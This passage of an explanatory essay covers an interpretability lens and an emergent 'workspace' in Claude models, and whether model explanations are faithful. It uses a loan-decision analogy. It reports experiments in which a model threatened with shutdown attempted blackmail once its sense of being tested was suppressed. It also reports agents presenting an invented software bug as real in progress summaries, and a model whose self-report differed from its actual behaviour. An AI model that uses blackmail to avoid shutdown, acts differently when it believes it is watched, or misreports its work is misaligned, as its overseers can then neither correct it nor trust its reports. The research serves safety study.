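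Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting what might have driven a model's behavior than for confirming it, because the lens will miss some concepts and raise false alarms. The study's blackmail test illustrates how hard it is to confirm a cause. Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognized that it was being tested. Nanda points out that removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, which could affect what it does next. He still thinks the result is some evidence for their conclusion.

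### What the finding means for the architecture view

Defenders of the architecture view can cite the J-space as support for Sloman's conjecture. This workspace-like organization inside Claude appears to serve both reports and flexible reasoning, and blocking it damaged these abilities while leaving many others intact. That is better evidence than the loan officer example, because nobody can block her workspace and keep the rest of her brain working.

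Engineers may have little reason to build the useful parts of a human-like architecture by hand if learning to predict text is enough to produce them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it, and that it was already present in the base model, which is trained only to predict text.

Nanda suggests why training might do this. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether the sport will matter. Many later processes might need that fact, so it is efficient to store it in one form that all of them can use. A bank's model that reads a file before the question might store "late payments" for the same reason.

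Engineers did not design the workspace, but they did design the transformer, in which every layer reads from and adds to a common set of activations. This may make a workspace easier to learn. The study did not compare transformers with networks that lack such a shared channel, so it does not show how much the training and the design each contributed.

A further experiment supports the view that training on explanations can change a model's decisions, even when nobody asks it to explain them. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to summarize its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. When they removed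 the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22.

### From the workspace to a true reason

Neither reading establishes that a model with a workspace gives faithful explanations. The Spanish passage shows the risk most clearly. After the exchange, the model named the language as French but kept writing in Spanish. The report was false because it came from the J-space and the writing did not. Similarly, a loan model could have "late payments" in its J-space and give that as the reason for a refusal, when an automatic process had refused the applicant because of her postcode.

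The lens also doesn't show how the model connects the words it lists. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight". Similarly, a list containing "late", "postcode" and "refuse" would not show the applicant whether late payments or the postcode led to the refusal. Because the lens works with single words or parts of words, it may also miss a reason that has no short name, such as a combination of late payments and a short history.

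A bank could adapt the Spanish test to its own model. It would replace "late" with "punctual" while the model read our applicant's file, then check whether the decision and the letter each changed. If both changed, the model probably used the stated reason in its decision. If only the letter changed, the bank would have grounds to suspect that the decision had a different basis, though the lens might also have captured only the part of the concept that the letter uses. Changing the payment record and running the application again would help to distinguish between these explanations.
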